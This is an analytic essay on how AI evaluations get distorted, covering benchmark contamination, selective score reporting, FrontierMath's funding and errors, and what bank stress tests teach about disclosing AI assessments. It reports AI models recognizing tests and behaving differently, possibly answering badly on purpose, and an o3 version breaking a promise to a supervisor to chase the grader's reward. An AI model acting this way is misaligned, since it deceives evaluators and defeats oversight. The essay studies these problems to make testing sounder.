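A developer can report every figure about a test honestly and still mislead readers if the test was known beforehand. Keeping questions secret protects fairly well against test material getting into an AI model's training data. It protects less well against a developer that tunes its models for the test or publishes only the best score, and hardly at all against a model that can recognize a test by its style.

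### Test material in the training data

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text and computer code, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them even though nobody intended it to. This is called contamination, and it makes the score partly a measure of memory. Suppose a model could solve 60 percent of a test's 500 tasks without having seen the answers, but it remembers the answers to 100 of them. It solves those 100 and 60 percent of the other 400, so it scores 68 percent.

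The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 public software projects, and the original human repair is also public. The AI model gets the report and the code as it stood before that repair, and must write its own repair that passes automatic checks it cannot see.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment on three AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another AI model prompted them about each task over 15 turns to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID.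 The prompting model had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another AI model to check the worst cases for leaks.

The experiment shows that all three AI models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that AI models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. When Epoch runs the test, it cuts off internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human repair. This prevents an AI model from looking up the answer during the test, but the model may still remember the answer from training.

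Test makers can protect the files with a password. They can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps AI developers find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers make the effort, and it does not remove copies of the answers elsewhere, such as in the original software projects.

Contamination can make an AI model look more or less safe than it is, depending on the test. It raises the score on a test of weapons knowledge, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A model that has learned the expected answers to an honesty test may look more honest than it is.

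### Tuning and choosing AI models for the test

A developer can prepare for a test without seeing its questions, by training on similar ones. It can also build several versions of an AI model, test them all and publish only the highest score. That score will be partly luck. If the versions are equally good and their scores vary randomly, then on average

*best score = true score + k × standard deviation of the random error*

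where *k* is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, let some developers test versions privately and choose which scores to publish, without telling everyone that this was possible. The scores come from visitors, who enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for images.

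The researchers entered two identical copies of one AI model to see how much luck mattered. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both good enough to release as far as the developers could tell. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. On the scale commonly used for such rankings, a 38-point lead means winning about 55 percent of the votes between the two models.

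Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. By the formula above, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. Versions that differ would probably produce a larger gain, though part of it would reflect better quality. The paper's simulations give no reliable figure, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

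To test the effect of tuning, Singh and colleagues also trained AI models on different mixtures of data and measured how often the models won on a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent raised the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but did little to improve performance on other tasks.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena and would benefit if its larger rivals lost their advantages. That is a reason to treat their criticism of the Arena's policies with caution, but anyone with access could repeat the experiment with identical copies. The researchers recommend setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

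Selection could distort a safety assessment in the same way. A developer might train ten versions of an AI model and release the one that gave the fewest dangerous answers in a test. This is a sensible way to choose, but that version's score will probably make it look safer than it is. The developer should test it again on new questions, since luck in the first test will not carry over to the second.

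### When an AI model recognizes a test

Test questions often look different from ordinary requests. They may be unusually tidy, or describe a situation that seems designed to draw out bad behavior. Even an AI model that has never seen the questions before could detect these differences and behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide a dangerous ability by answering badly.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They scored each record from 0 to 1 by its share of "test" answers.

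The researchers then calculated how often an AI model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen test record than to a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the same company's older ones, although Anthropic's weakest was also a smaller type of model.

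These figures depend on how researchers measure them. Questions that worked well on one AI model could work badly on another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Records of real use also looked more like tests when they came from some AI models than from others. The records came from public sources and may not resemble most users' private conversations.

The study measures how well AI models can recognize tests when asked. It does not show whether they consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or whether they change their behavior as a result. In other research, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in its training and 80 percent later. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered an AI model's internal signals of test awareness, and its behavior on safety tests changed. Some AI models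 may therefore do well partly because they recognize the test.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use. This costs more and may require access to users' private conversations. Evaluators could also publish a recognition score beside each safety result, as Li and colleagues recommend, so readers know which results to trust less.

### When an AI model aims at the score

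Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. A grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what the developer wants, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

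Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found a way to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they made two copies of an AI model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behavior while the company's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

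*gap = rate of the behavior when only the grader favors it − rate when only the leadership favors it*

An AI model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, while one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. In one test, the AI model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each version broke its promise.

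| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise in almost 90 percent of cases before it read the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed its behavior. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise most of the time. An evaluator who saw only the second result would have thought the model was fairly honest.

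Højmark and colleagues checked their method on AI models that another organization had trained to cheat on programming tests. These models should be more sensitive to the grader than the original models were. On a choice between two styles of code, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the public version of o3 had further training. The tasks were also short, and the AI models did not always recall the documents when they needed them. The experiment still suggests a risk in publishing how assessors score an AI model. The researchers changed the AI model's behavior just by adding documents about the grader to its training data. A published scoring guide that entered the data could have a similar effect, though probably a much weaker one, since the researchers wrote thousands of documents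 for the purpose.

### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

The obvious defense against contamination is a held-out test, whose questions are hidden from developers and AI models. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, shows how difficult this is to arrange. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and in December 2024 it announced a record score for o3. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known that an AI company was involved, and Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to say so publicly. After complaints, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing.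 OpenAI would get those problems without the solutions.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum discussion. OpenAI staff said the company had not used the problems to develop o3, and no evidence has emerged that it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it before an independent test. A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to choose between versions of an AI model.

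The 50 problems were meant to settle such doubts. If an AI model did much better on the 250 problems with available solutions than on the 50 equally hard problems without them, the developer had probably used the solutions. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model that scores about 30 percent, a gap of up to 14 points could easily be due to chance. In 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, found no public results for the set kept from OpenAI.

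A larger held-out set would be more informative but would cost more to write. It would also become less secret with use, because an evaluator testing an AI model that runs on its developer's computers has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that developers that host their own AI models can collect every request that Chatbot Arena sends them. An evaluator can ask a developer not to keep the questions, but usually can't check whether the developer has kept them.

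Letting an outside evaluator hold the questions therefore helps only if the evaluator is independent. Epoch could test any company's AI models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it could not show the commissioned problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Even a mathematician who wanted to check the problems would have needed consent from OpenAI, whose own models were tested on them. Public funding or equal fees from several developers would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but governments or developers would have to agree to pay.

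### New questions and retired ones

An evaluator can also keep writing new questions, or use unsolved problems, which have no known answer to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

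By the end of October, people or AI models had solved 17 of them. Epoch AI compares the date of each solution with the end date of a model's training data, to make sure that the model could not have learned the solution in training. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so a full run could cost up to $20,400.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers developers, for a fee, the programs that check solutions to a related set of unsolved problems. All developers get the same terms, and none gets exclusive access. This avoids the most damaging feature of the earlier deal with OpenAI. But each problem is used up once it is solved, and new ones take a lot of work to create.

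Checking answers can also take a lot of work if a computer cannot do it. Experts spent two days at Harvard intensively reviewing AI-written proofs for another test, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Unsolved problems are less useful for judging whether an AI model is dangerous. An evaluator usually wants to know whether the model can give correct advice about a known biological method, and that requires questions with known answers. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. If a model's score rises from 50 to 60 percent on a new set, the evaluator can't tell whether its ability has improved unless some questions appear in both sets.

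An evaluator can also keep questions secret while they are in use and publish them after retiring the test. Outsiders can then check past results, and developers gain little because nobody will use those questions again. But outsiders may find a serious error years too late, and developers can use the old questions to tune their AI models for the next test if it is similar. An evaluator might never be able to publish questions about making weapons.

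### How secrecy hides faulty tests

Errors in a secret test may go unnoticed for a long time because only the author and a few reviewers see each question. If an AI model correctly answers a question whose answer key is wrong, its response may be counted as a mistake. When a question is public, someone who gets a different answer can report the discrepancy.

This happened with FrontierMath. In May 2026, a year and a half after the announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, together 42 percent of the original set. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

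Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections to FrontierMath, but the ranking of AI models stayed similar, so people who used the test to compare models were not badly misled. In a frontier AI assessment, the score itself can matter more than the ranking. Suppose a developer treats a score of 70 percent or higher on a biology test as a sign of danger, and its model knows the answers to 90 percent of the questions. If the official answers to 30 percent of the questions are wrong, the model will score only about 63 percent and seem safe.

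Publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will find its faults quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and three software developers had reviewed each task, yet Epoch estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, according to the same February 2026 statement that reported contamination. In some of these tasks, the automatic checks rejected any repair that did not use a particular name for a piece of code, even though the task description never mentioned that name.

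OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had found hard, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole test. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of all 500, so Epoch's estimate was too low. Contamination also helps an AI model more on tasks with such faults, because the model can't infer an arbitrary name from the task description but may reproduce it if the human repair was in its training data. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a top score of 97 percent as of September 2026. If the faulty tasks were still in the test, the leading AI model must have passed most of them, either by guessing the hidden requirements or by reproducing them from its training data.

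An evaluator can look for faults in a test without publishing the questions. It can pay a second group of experts to answer them without seeing the official answers, then report how often the two sets of answers differ. AI models can now do some of this checking, as they did for FrontierMath. But an evaluator that sends its secret questions to a developer's AI model may also be giving them to the developer.

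## Which lessons from bank stress tests hold for AI assessments

When evaluators keep AI tests secret, or regulators keep supervisory models secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Only a handful of authors have explicitly compared the two fields, and their proposals have not been put into practice.

### Who has made the comparison

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes a project that began in December 2024, when the company gathered experts on eight fields, including aircraft, medicines, nuclear power and banking. It concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and places bank stress tests among the more flexible systems, where testing may serve mainly to reveal risks rather than to trigger enforcement. That description fits the European test better than the American one, which sets capital requirements by formula.

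The law professor Kathryn Judge argues in the project's banking study, *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*, that regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the fallout. In 2009 they could contain it, because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. If the same is true of AI regulators, an agency with no power to delay the release of a dangerous model may prefer not to look for the danger in public.

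The most detailed proposal comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It covers AI models that developers use internally and would begin as a voluntary scheme. Developers would add safeguards in proportion to a model's risk, much as banks hold more capital against riskier assets. One of Mehta's three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving AI model could do:

*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

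Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely used systems. The other two measures are the hours experts have spent testing the model and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta expects developers to game these measures, as banks have gamed their risk weights. Suppose a developer rates its AI model 0.5 for autonomy and 0.4 for reach, which multiplies its training compute by 0.20. An evaluator using standard tables rates the same model 0.8 and 0.5, for a multiplier of 0.40. Mehta would have the developer disclose both multipliers, much like the EBA's abandoned plan to publish each bank's figure beside its supervisor's. Mehta also wants the standard tables to set a floor. International bank rules stop a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard one. The same floor would raise the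 developer's multiplier from 0.20 to 0.29.

Other authors are more interested in giving AI regulators the powers that bank regulators have than in copying stress tests. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills wants officials to be able to read developers' internal documents, interview their staff and delay releases. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes an industry body that would police AI developers under a government agency's oversight, as similar bodies do in finance.

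*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) comes closer to disclosure. It considers testing financial firms' AI on standard tasks. It predicts that firms would optimize for those tasks, but suggests that designing the tasks with "constructive ambiguity" could make this harder. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also applies ideas from bank stress testing to AI, starting with the risk to a single institution that lets an AI system make important decisions.

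The phrase "AI stress test" can also refer to a test of financial firms rather than of AI models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of financial firms' resilience.

None of these works examines the parts of an AI assessment separately to determine which should be public. Unless attributed to a named author, the conclusions below are inferences from the evidence on banks and on AI tests.

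### Where the two cases differ

| | US bank stress test | Frontier AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Fed | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Do all firms face the same test? | Yes, with extra parts for some banks | Mostly no |
| What follows from the result | A formula sets required capital | Usually the developer's own judgment |
| Who can act on it | The Fed, investors and creditors | The developer, customers and, to a limited extent, governments |
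| Is the content dangerous? | No | Sometimes |
| How fast does the tested thing change? | Loans over months or years, trading positions within a day | AI models over weeks or months, safeguards within a day |
| Can it read the test? | No, though its managers can | Yes |

The Fed's results are comparable because it applies the same equations to every bank. If one AI developer reports 60 percent on its own test and another reports 70 percent on a different one, readers cannot tell which AI model is more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that weaknesses in current evaluations make it harder to compare AI models with each other and over time. A single compulsory test would make comparison easier, but every developer's assessment would then miss the same risks. Mehta lists shared test suites among the links between developers that a regulator should watch.

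A bank stress test also covers a whole firm, while an AI assessment usually covers one model. A developer may have a well-tested public product and also use a riskier unreleased model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

People who read a bad AI result can do less about it than a bank's investors can. Mehta points out that no market continually reprices the risk an AI developer poses. Even a publicly traded developer's shareholders bear little of the harm from a biological attack, and they may welcome evidence that its model is highly capable. Customers could apply some pressure. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests regulated companies might treat a planned US government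 checkpoint for AI models as a seal of inspection. But a bank buying software will worry mostly about its own security and legal duties.

The US government has limited formal power too. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful AI models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the order does not authorize compulsory licensing, although developers may feel they have little choice but to take part.

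### Results

The case for publishing each named firm's results applies well to AI assessments. Some economists feared that naming weak banks would cause runs or stop banks from sharing risk (the Hirshleifer effect). Creditors who read that a bank might fail can cause it to fail, but publishing an AI model's test score does not make the model more capable of harm. AI developers also do not insure one another against bad test results, so the Hirshleifer effect hardly applies.

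An attacker can still learn from a bad result which AI model to use. This is most serious when the developer has already released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because nobody can recall the copies. Mehta observes that AI has no equivalent of a central bank, which can lend to troubled banks after its other precautions have failed.

Testing an AI model before release comes closest to the Treasury's 2009 promise, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model before anyone outside sees the score. If people can already download the model, the evaluator might publish the main finding immediately but delay details of what the model does best.

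### Thresholds and decision rules

Investors learned less from European bank stress test results after the EBA dropped its pass mark, because they could not see what consequences a weak result would have. AI assessment results are also less informative if the developer has not said how it would respond to them. Because Anthropic had published its threshold for accelerated research, Cotra could argue from a heavily redacted report that the company had already crossed it. Not every developer has such a definite threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of zero for numerical thresholds because it contained none.

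A published threshold also gives a developer a strong reason to score just below it, such as 69 percent when a score of 70 would require expensive safeguards. US banks have little reason to aim for one particular figure, because a bank's capital buffer mostly rises in step with its projected losses. An AI model that has learned the threshold might also do badly on purpose.

Mehta would raise requirements gradually, based on past measurements, and add a few announced triggers for sudden jumps in ability. Evaluators could also publish a rule about ability without naming a score, such as requiring extra safeguards for any AI model that does as well as human specialists. If the specialists answer the same secret questions as the model, the score to stay below is not available beforehand to the developer or the model.

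The US government has chosen more secrecy for AI assessments. Its June 2026 order calls for a classified process to test AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The secrecy is easier to defend while the scheme is voluntary. If developers of covered models had binding duties, they could argue, as the banks did, that they are entitled to see the rules they must obey.

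### Threat scenarios and test questions

In an AI assessment, the scenario describes who might misuse the AI model or how the model might escape control. For example, it could describe an attacker with basic scientific training and several months to work. Publishing the scenario lets readers look for what it leaves out, as publishing a bank scenario does. Anyone could see that the Fed's 2022 and 2023 scenarios did not test for the rise in interest rates that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail.

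The Fed has to withhold each scenario until after the balance sheet date because banks could otherwise sell the assets that would lose the most under it. A general description of an attacker is much less useful to an AI developer trying to game a test, so it can be published beforehand, while outsiders still have time to point out dangers it leaves out.

Evaluators have two good reasons to limit the detail in published scenarios. A very specific scenario could give an attacker a plan. Developers might also prepare for that scenario and neglect others, a problem the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, sees in bank stress tests too. Evaluators could counter this narrow preparation with reverse stress tests, which start from a disaster and work backwards to what would have to go wrong. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), which researches financial crises, wants bank supervisors to use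 reverse stress tests more. They seem well suited to AI because evaluators have no past AI catastrophes to base scenarios on.

The questions used to test AI models should usually stay secret. Banks have argued for seeing the Fed's equations because they need to plan and because the equations determine a legal requirement. An AI developer can plan its safety work without seeing the questions if it knows which abilities the evaluator will test. Published questions could also end up in training data, which would make later scores unreliable.

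The strongest argument against keeping test questions secret is that errors in them can go unnoticed, as happened with FrontierMath. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret should therefore have independent experts check them, and should publish how many errors the experts found.

### Scoring methods

The scoring method in an AI assessment turns raw observations into a result, as a supervisory model does in a bank stress test. Much of the information specified in the STREAM standard, including how much effort the testers put in, is as safe to publish as the Fed's description of its nine-quarter calculation.

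Mehta's measure of testing effort shows how an evaluator could report this. It is

*weighted testing hours = hours × independence × access*

added up over all the testers. Mehta's illustrative weights for access are 1.0 for testers who can examine the AI model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests. For fully independent testers, 300 hours with complete access would count for more than 1,000 hours of sending requests. The exact weights are placeholders, and a developer could inflate the total with unskilled testers. But a reader would at least learn that "1,000 hours of testing" may mean very little.

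Publishing the detailed marking guide is riskier, because it could end up in training data and encourage the kind of reward-seeking that researchers found in o3. But if the guide is kept secret, the evaluator could change it after seeing an unwelcome result.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would help to prevent this. Changing even one word of the file produces a different code. The evaluator would publish the code before the test and show the guide to a regulator afterwards. The regulator could then confirm that the evaluator had not altered the guide, but the code would not help the regulator judge the guide's quality.

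### Fixing the tested version and hiding the test date

Under its 2026 rules, the Fed tests banks using their balance sheets as of 30 September, a date that falls before it publishes the draft scenario. An AI evaluator could likewise require the developer to name the exact model it will release before the developer learns any details of the test. The developer could give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Customers would still need someone to check that the released model had the same fingerprint, but this is easier than confirming that a bank still holds the loans it held in September.

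This would stop a developer from tuning the AI model after seeing the test, or testing many versions and reporting only the best. It would not work for long, because the developer may soon change the weights, and changes to the instructions, tools or filters around the model can make it more dangerous even if the weights stay the same. Evaluators would need to repeat the main tests after any substantial change.

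An AI evaluator that publishes its questions after each test would also need new ones for the next test, because the next AI model may be trained on the published questions and pass for that reason. The Fed can publish a scenario in October because it writes another one for the following year.

The Fed also guards against window dressing by choosing an unpredictable date for its global market shock. This works for AI products already in public use, since an evaluator could open ordinary customer accounts and test the safeguards on random days. If a developer relaxed its filters on one day in ten to save money, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one of those days, and 22 would have a 90 percent chance.

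Testing on an unpredictable date helps little before release, because the developer has to know that the evaluator is coming. It also does not stop an AI model from recognizing a test by its style. Random checks of AI models in internal use would require continuing access to the developer's systems.

### Sample questions and notice of changes

Starting in 2019, the Fed published projected losses on hypothetical loans as a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. An AI evaluator could similarly publish a few sample questions so that readers could judge whether the test resembled real scientific work or a school exam.

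A few sample questions are not enough to find a test's faults reliably. If a fifth of the questions have errors, five chosen at random have a one in three chance of containing none. With 20 random questions, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The samples must also be random, because an evaluator that picks them will probably pick good ones. On a test about weapons, random samples may be too dangerous to publish, so the evaluator would publish a few harmless examples and give the random ones to independent experts.

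Publishing sample questions can also weaken the test, just as publishing hypothetical portfolios gave banks clues to the Fed's equations. An AI developer needs only a few examples to learn a test's format, and can then generate thousands of similar questions for training. The samples could also help an AI model recognize the real test. Evaluators would do better to publish retired questions and change the format occasionally.

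The Fed's new rules require it to seek public comment before making a material change to a supervisory model. Readers of AI assessments would also benefit from knowing when a test has changed. Suppose an AI model scored 60 percent last year and its successor scores 75 percent on a revised test. If the old model scores 70 percent on the revised test, the change of method accounts for ten points of the increase and the new model for five. An evaluator can publish this comparison without revealing any test questions.

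Waiting for comments before changing a test suits AI less well than banking. Mehta notes that AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. An evaluator that discovered a new way to get dangerous help from an AI model should test for it immediately. OFHEO's experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the clearest example of the danger of a method that is hard to change. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting rules every year, with a faster procedure for emergencies. For most changes to AI tests, an explanation published with the results would be enough.

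### A biological weapons assessment

The US government relies on voluntary agreements to assess AI models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, evaluates major developers' models for national security risks, including biological ones. Suppose instead that, before a developer released a model, the law required an assessment of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

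In this hypothetical case, the developer first freezes the version of the AI model it plans to release. An outside evaluator with security clearance tests that version on 200 secret questions, once with its safeguards on and once with them off. Specialists answer the same questions. Under the published rule, a model that matches the specialists needs extra protection against misuse.

With its safeguards off, the AI model answers 66 percent of the questions correctly, while the specialists average 55 percent. The margin of error is about seven points, so the model probably does better than the average specialist on this test. With the safeguards on, it refuses almost every question and scores 4 percent. The evaluator then asks ten testers to get around the safeguards, and three succeed.

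*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early proposal for such tests, suggested that developers could share risk assessments with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public. These readers would not all need the same version.

| | The public sees | The regulator sees | The outside evaluator sees | Risk that the restriction addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | All the overall scores, the margin of error and the specialists' average | Also the scores by topic | The same as the regulator | Attackers learning where the AI model is most useful |
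| Decision rule | The full rule, before the test | The same | The same | None, because nothing is secret |
| Threat scenario | A general description of the attacker | The full scenario | The full scenario | Giving an attacker a plan |
| Questions | Their number and format, and a harmless example | All of them, in a secure room | All of them | Misuse and contamination |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and how often two markers disagreed | The full marking guide | The full marking guide | An AI model learning to aim at the score |
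| Ways around the safeguards | That three of ten testers succeeded, and whether the developer has fixed the faults | The methods, and proof of the repair | The methods, and access to retest | Misuse before the repair |
| How the developer trained the AI model | Nothing beyond what it chooses to publish | Details that bear on the result | Only what the test requires | Rivals copying trade secrets |

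The developer would see its scores and the faults in its safeguards but not the questions. The evaluator would therefore have to run the model on computers the developer could not monitor, so the developer would have to hand over a copy of a very valuable model. A secure site under joint control would reduce the risk of theft but cost more and take longer to arrange.

The public needs all the overall scores. The 4 percent score alone would make the AI model look harmless, while readers who saw only the 66 percent would overlook the safeguards. The report should also disclose how well the model could tell the test from ordinary use, because if it recognized the test and held back, even 66 percent would understate its ability.

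The regulator's version of the report is itself a security risk. Wills acknowledges that access to developers' information could make supervisors a target for hackers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that cannot afford their own experts, but more people could then leak a report. Regulators could limit that risk by sending every state only the topic scores and keeping the questions and the methods for defeating safeguards in one secure room.

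### Whether AI tests are too immature to standardize

Some critics think comparing AI assessments with established safety tests gives the AI tests too much credit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses the example of car crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometers per hour, engineers expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they understand the physics. Researchers have no comparable theory of how AI models behave. A model that behaves well on one set of questions may behave badly on a slightly different set, and nobody can say how likely that is.

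The Fed's stress tests draw on decades of data on how borrowers default when unemployment rises, but their equations can fail when the future differs from the past. The tests project losses in dollars, which the Fed can subtract from a bank's capital, whereas there is no agreed way to convert an AI model's score of 66 percent on a biology test into a probability of an attack. Mehta raises the same concern about the measures in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which might borrow banking's appearance of rigor without the conditions that make bank rules work.

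The institutions are missing as well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US research organization, found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation of frontier AI gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors, most of which do not yet exist.

This is a strong objection to an AI version of the stress capital buffer. A formula that turned a test score into a legal requirement would make developers concentrate on a number that nobody fully understands, and it could be as hard to change as OFHEO's. Microsoft's experts also warned that early design choices are hard to undo. Tarullo argues in a paper for Brookings (2024), a US think tank, that even the Fed's test lost some of its force with age, becoming diluted and "more routinized".

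The immaturity of AI tests is a much weaker objection to disclosure than to standardizing the tests themselves. Readers need to know how many questions an immature test had, how people performed on it and what went wrong before they can judge it, whereas they can take a mature test partly on trust. Governments could standardize this kind of reporting first and let evaluators go on experimenting with the tests.

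### When developers grade themselves

The other main objection is that the Fed is a poor model for AI because it calculates banks' results itself, whereas AI developers often write the test, run it, mark it and decide what the result means. In this respect they are more like European banks, although those banks have to follow the EBA's method and answer supervisors' challenges. Even with those constraints, Niepmann and Stebunovs found signs that banks gamed the tests.

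Keeping test questions from the public protects against misuse and accidental contamination, whoever wrote them, but it cannot stop a developer from preparing for questions it wrote itself. A held-out test, a fixed version and an unpredictable date therefore provide their main benefits only if an outside evaluator chooses at least some of the questions and has the right to publish the results.

A developer's own tests would still be useful because the developer knows its AI model best and can test it throughout training, while an outsider may have only a few weeks. The Systemic Risk Centre recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models and run their stress tests at the same time. Developers and outside evaluators could likewise each design their own tests and run them at the same time, and readers would learn from any differences between the two sets of conclusions.

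An outside evaluator can also become too close to the developer. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. The industry body proposed in Lawfare would face a similar danger because its members would be the companies it policed, though a government agency would oversee it. Wills warns that government supervisors may defer to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, or use their discretion arbitrarily.

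The Fed can demand a bank's loan data and assume high losses if the data are poor, whereas METR could examine only what Anthropic agreed to show it. An AI evaluator could follow the Fed in assuming the worst, by treating an ability as dangerous whenever the developer refused to let anyone test it. A voluntary evaluator could publish that judgment, but only a regulator with legal powers could make the developer act on it.
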